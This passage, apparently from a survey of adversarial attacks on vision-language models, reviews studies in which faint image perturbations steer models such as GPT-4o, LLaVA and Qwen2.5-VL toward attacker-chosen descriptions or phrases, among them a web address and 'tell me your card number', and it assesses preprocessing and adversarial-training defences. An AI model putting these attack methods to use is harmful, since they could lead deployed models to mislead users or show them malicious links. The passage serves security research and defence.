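so p is at most about 0.42, or 0.45 after allowing for rounding. The figure of 61.7% is therefore not comparable with the 66.7% that Jia and colleagues report, and the gap between universal and image-specific attacks is wider than the two numbers suggest.

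Lu and colleagues also checked the descriptions for three keywords per target. On GPT-4o, 52.0% of the descriptions of new pictures contained at least one keyword, 34.5% at least two and 9.9% all three. So at least 9.7% of all descriptions, about one in six of the successes, scored above 0.3 without containing any keyword. Some of these may use a synonym, and others may match the target only loosely.

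Requiring all three keywords may be too strict. FOA met that standard only 20.1% of the time even on the pictures it was computed for, and an accurate description of the target might also leave out a keyword. The looser measures do separate real attacks from chance. When Lu and colleagues reused FOA's perturbations on new pictures, only 3.3% of GPT-4o's descriptions scored above 0.3 and only 4.5% contained any keyword. The universal attack therefore usually steered GPT-4o's descriptions towards the target but seldom reproduced the target in detail.

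### Disrupting an answer and inserting chosen words

Some attackers need the model's answer to contain exact words, such as a web address that a user might click. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured separately how often an attack changed an answer and how often it inserted the attacker's content. Their attack combined two published methods. The first produces an image that pushes small open models towards a chosen phrase whatever the user asks. The second turns that image into faint noise to add to ordinary pictures, with an L∞ limit of 16/255.

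They tested seven phrases on seven pictures and compared 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the clean picture and one to the altered version. A program that compares wording counted 66.4% of the answers as disrupted. A judge model, which assessed meaning, rated 46.6% as substantially or completely disrupted. Only 50 answers, or 0.76%, contained anything related to the target, and two contained the target itself. In both, Qwen2.5-VL included the chosen web address when asked to extract the text from a screenshot of code.

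Liu and Lao describe disruption as roughly 90 times as common as insertion. That ratio uses the program's count, which includes answers that were only reworded. The judge's count gives a ratio of about 62. One of the four models, BLIP-2, never changed its answer in 2,205 pairs. Excluding BLIP-2 raises the judge's rates to 70% for disruption and 1.1% for insertion but leaves the ratio unchanged.

Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 may resist such attacks because it compresses each picture into 32 units before passing it to the language model. However, X-Transfer cut the caption score of a larger BLIP-2 model by 64.1% with a tighter limit on the size of the perturbation, which is evidence against compression as a general explanation. Both results fit better with another of Liu and Lao's suggestions, that the step that turns the image into faint noise removed whatever would have affected BLIP-2.

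That step probably also explains much of the low insertion rate, because it uses CLIP embeddings, which represent the topic of a phrase better than its exact words. When the target was "tell me your card number", for example, one model described a scanned bill as containing an account number. Similarly, after an X-Transfer attack aimed at the sentence "I am going to destroy all of your belongings", LLaVA described a city with luggage and bags.

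Attackers who have the model's parameters can optimise directly for exact words and do much better. Liu and Lao cite Schlarmann and Hein (2023), who made captions contain chosen web addresses with changes of only 1/255, and Bailey and colleagues, whose altered images controlled LLaVA's output in at least 80% of tests. Perturbations can therefore insert chosen words more reliably than they did in *VisInject*, but the gap in that paper still shows that a high rate of disrupted answers is poor evidence that an attacker can choose the words.

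Liu and Lao also tried one of their successful pictures on GPT-4o. The model mentioned distortion in the image, read the code correctly and did not output the address. This single trial is weak evidence about commercial models in general.

### Defences

The simplest defence alters the picture before the model processes it. Jia and colleagues tested six such methods on six commercial models, using 100 pairs of pictures. Without a defence, their attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on these pairs, compared with 75.0% on the full set of 1,000, so the smaller sample was somewhat easier to attack.

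JPEG compression lowered the success rate only to 80.3%, and reducing the number of colours lowered it to 77.8%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among nearby pixels, lowered it to 60.5%. DISCO, a network trained to remove perturbations, worked best, lowering it to 58.7%. The attack was not designed to get past any of these defences. An attacker who computed gradients through them could probably succeed more often, as happened with JPEG compression in the tests on agents that read web-shop pages.

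Adversarial training of the image encoder gave much stronger protection against universal perturbations. Huang and colleagues tested two CLIP encoders that other researchers had trained to withstand changes of 2/255. X-Transfer's usual perturbation, with a budget of 12/255, reduced their average performance by 13.4% and 6.6%, compared with 69% or more for ordinary encoders. Both encoders were more vulnerable to other kinds of change. A universal perturbation designed to keep the L2 norm small reduced their performance by 58.3% and 27.0%, and a universal patch by about 96%.

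The patch was penalised for covering more of the picture but had no strict size limit, so it may have hidden part of what the encoder needed to recognise. These tests used untargeted attacks on the encoders alone, so they don't measure how well a language model built on such an encoder would resist an attack meant to produce a description chosen by the attacker. Adversarial training also takes so much computation that it is hard to apply to the huge web collections used to train CLIP models.
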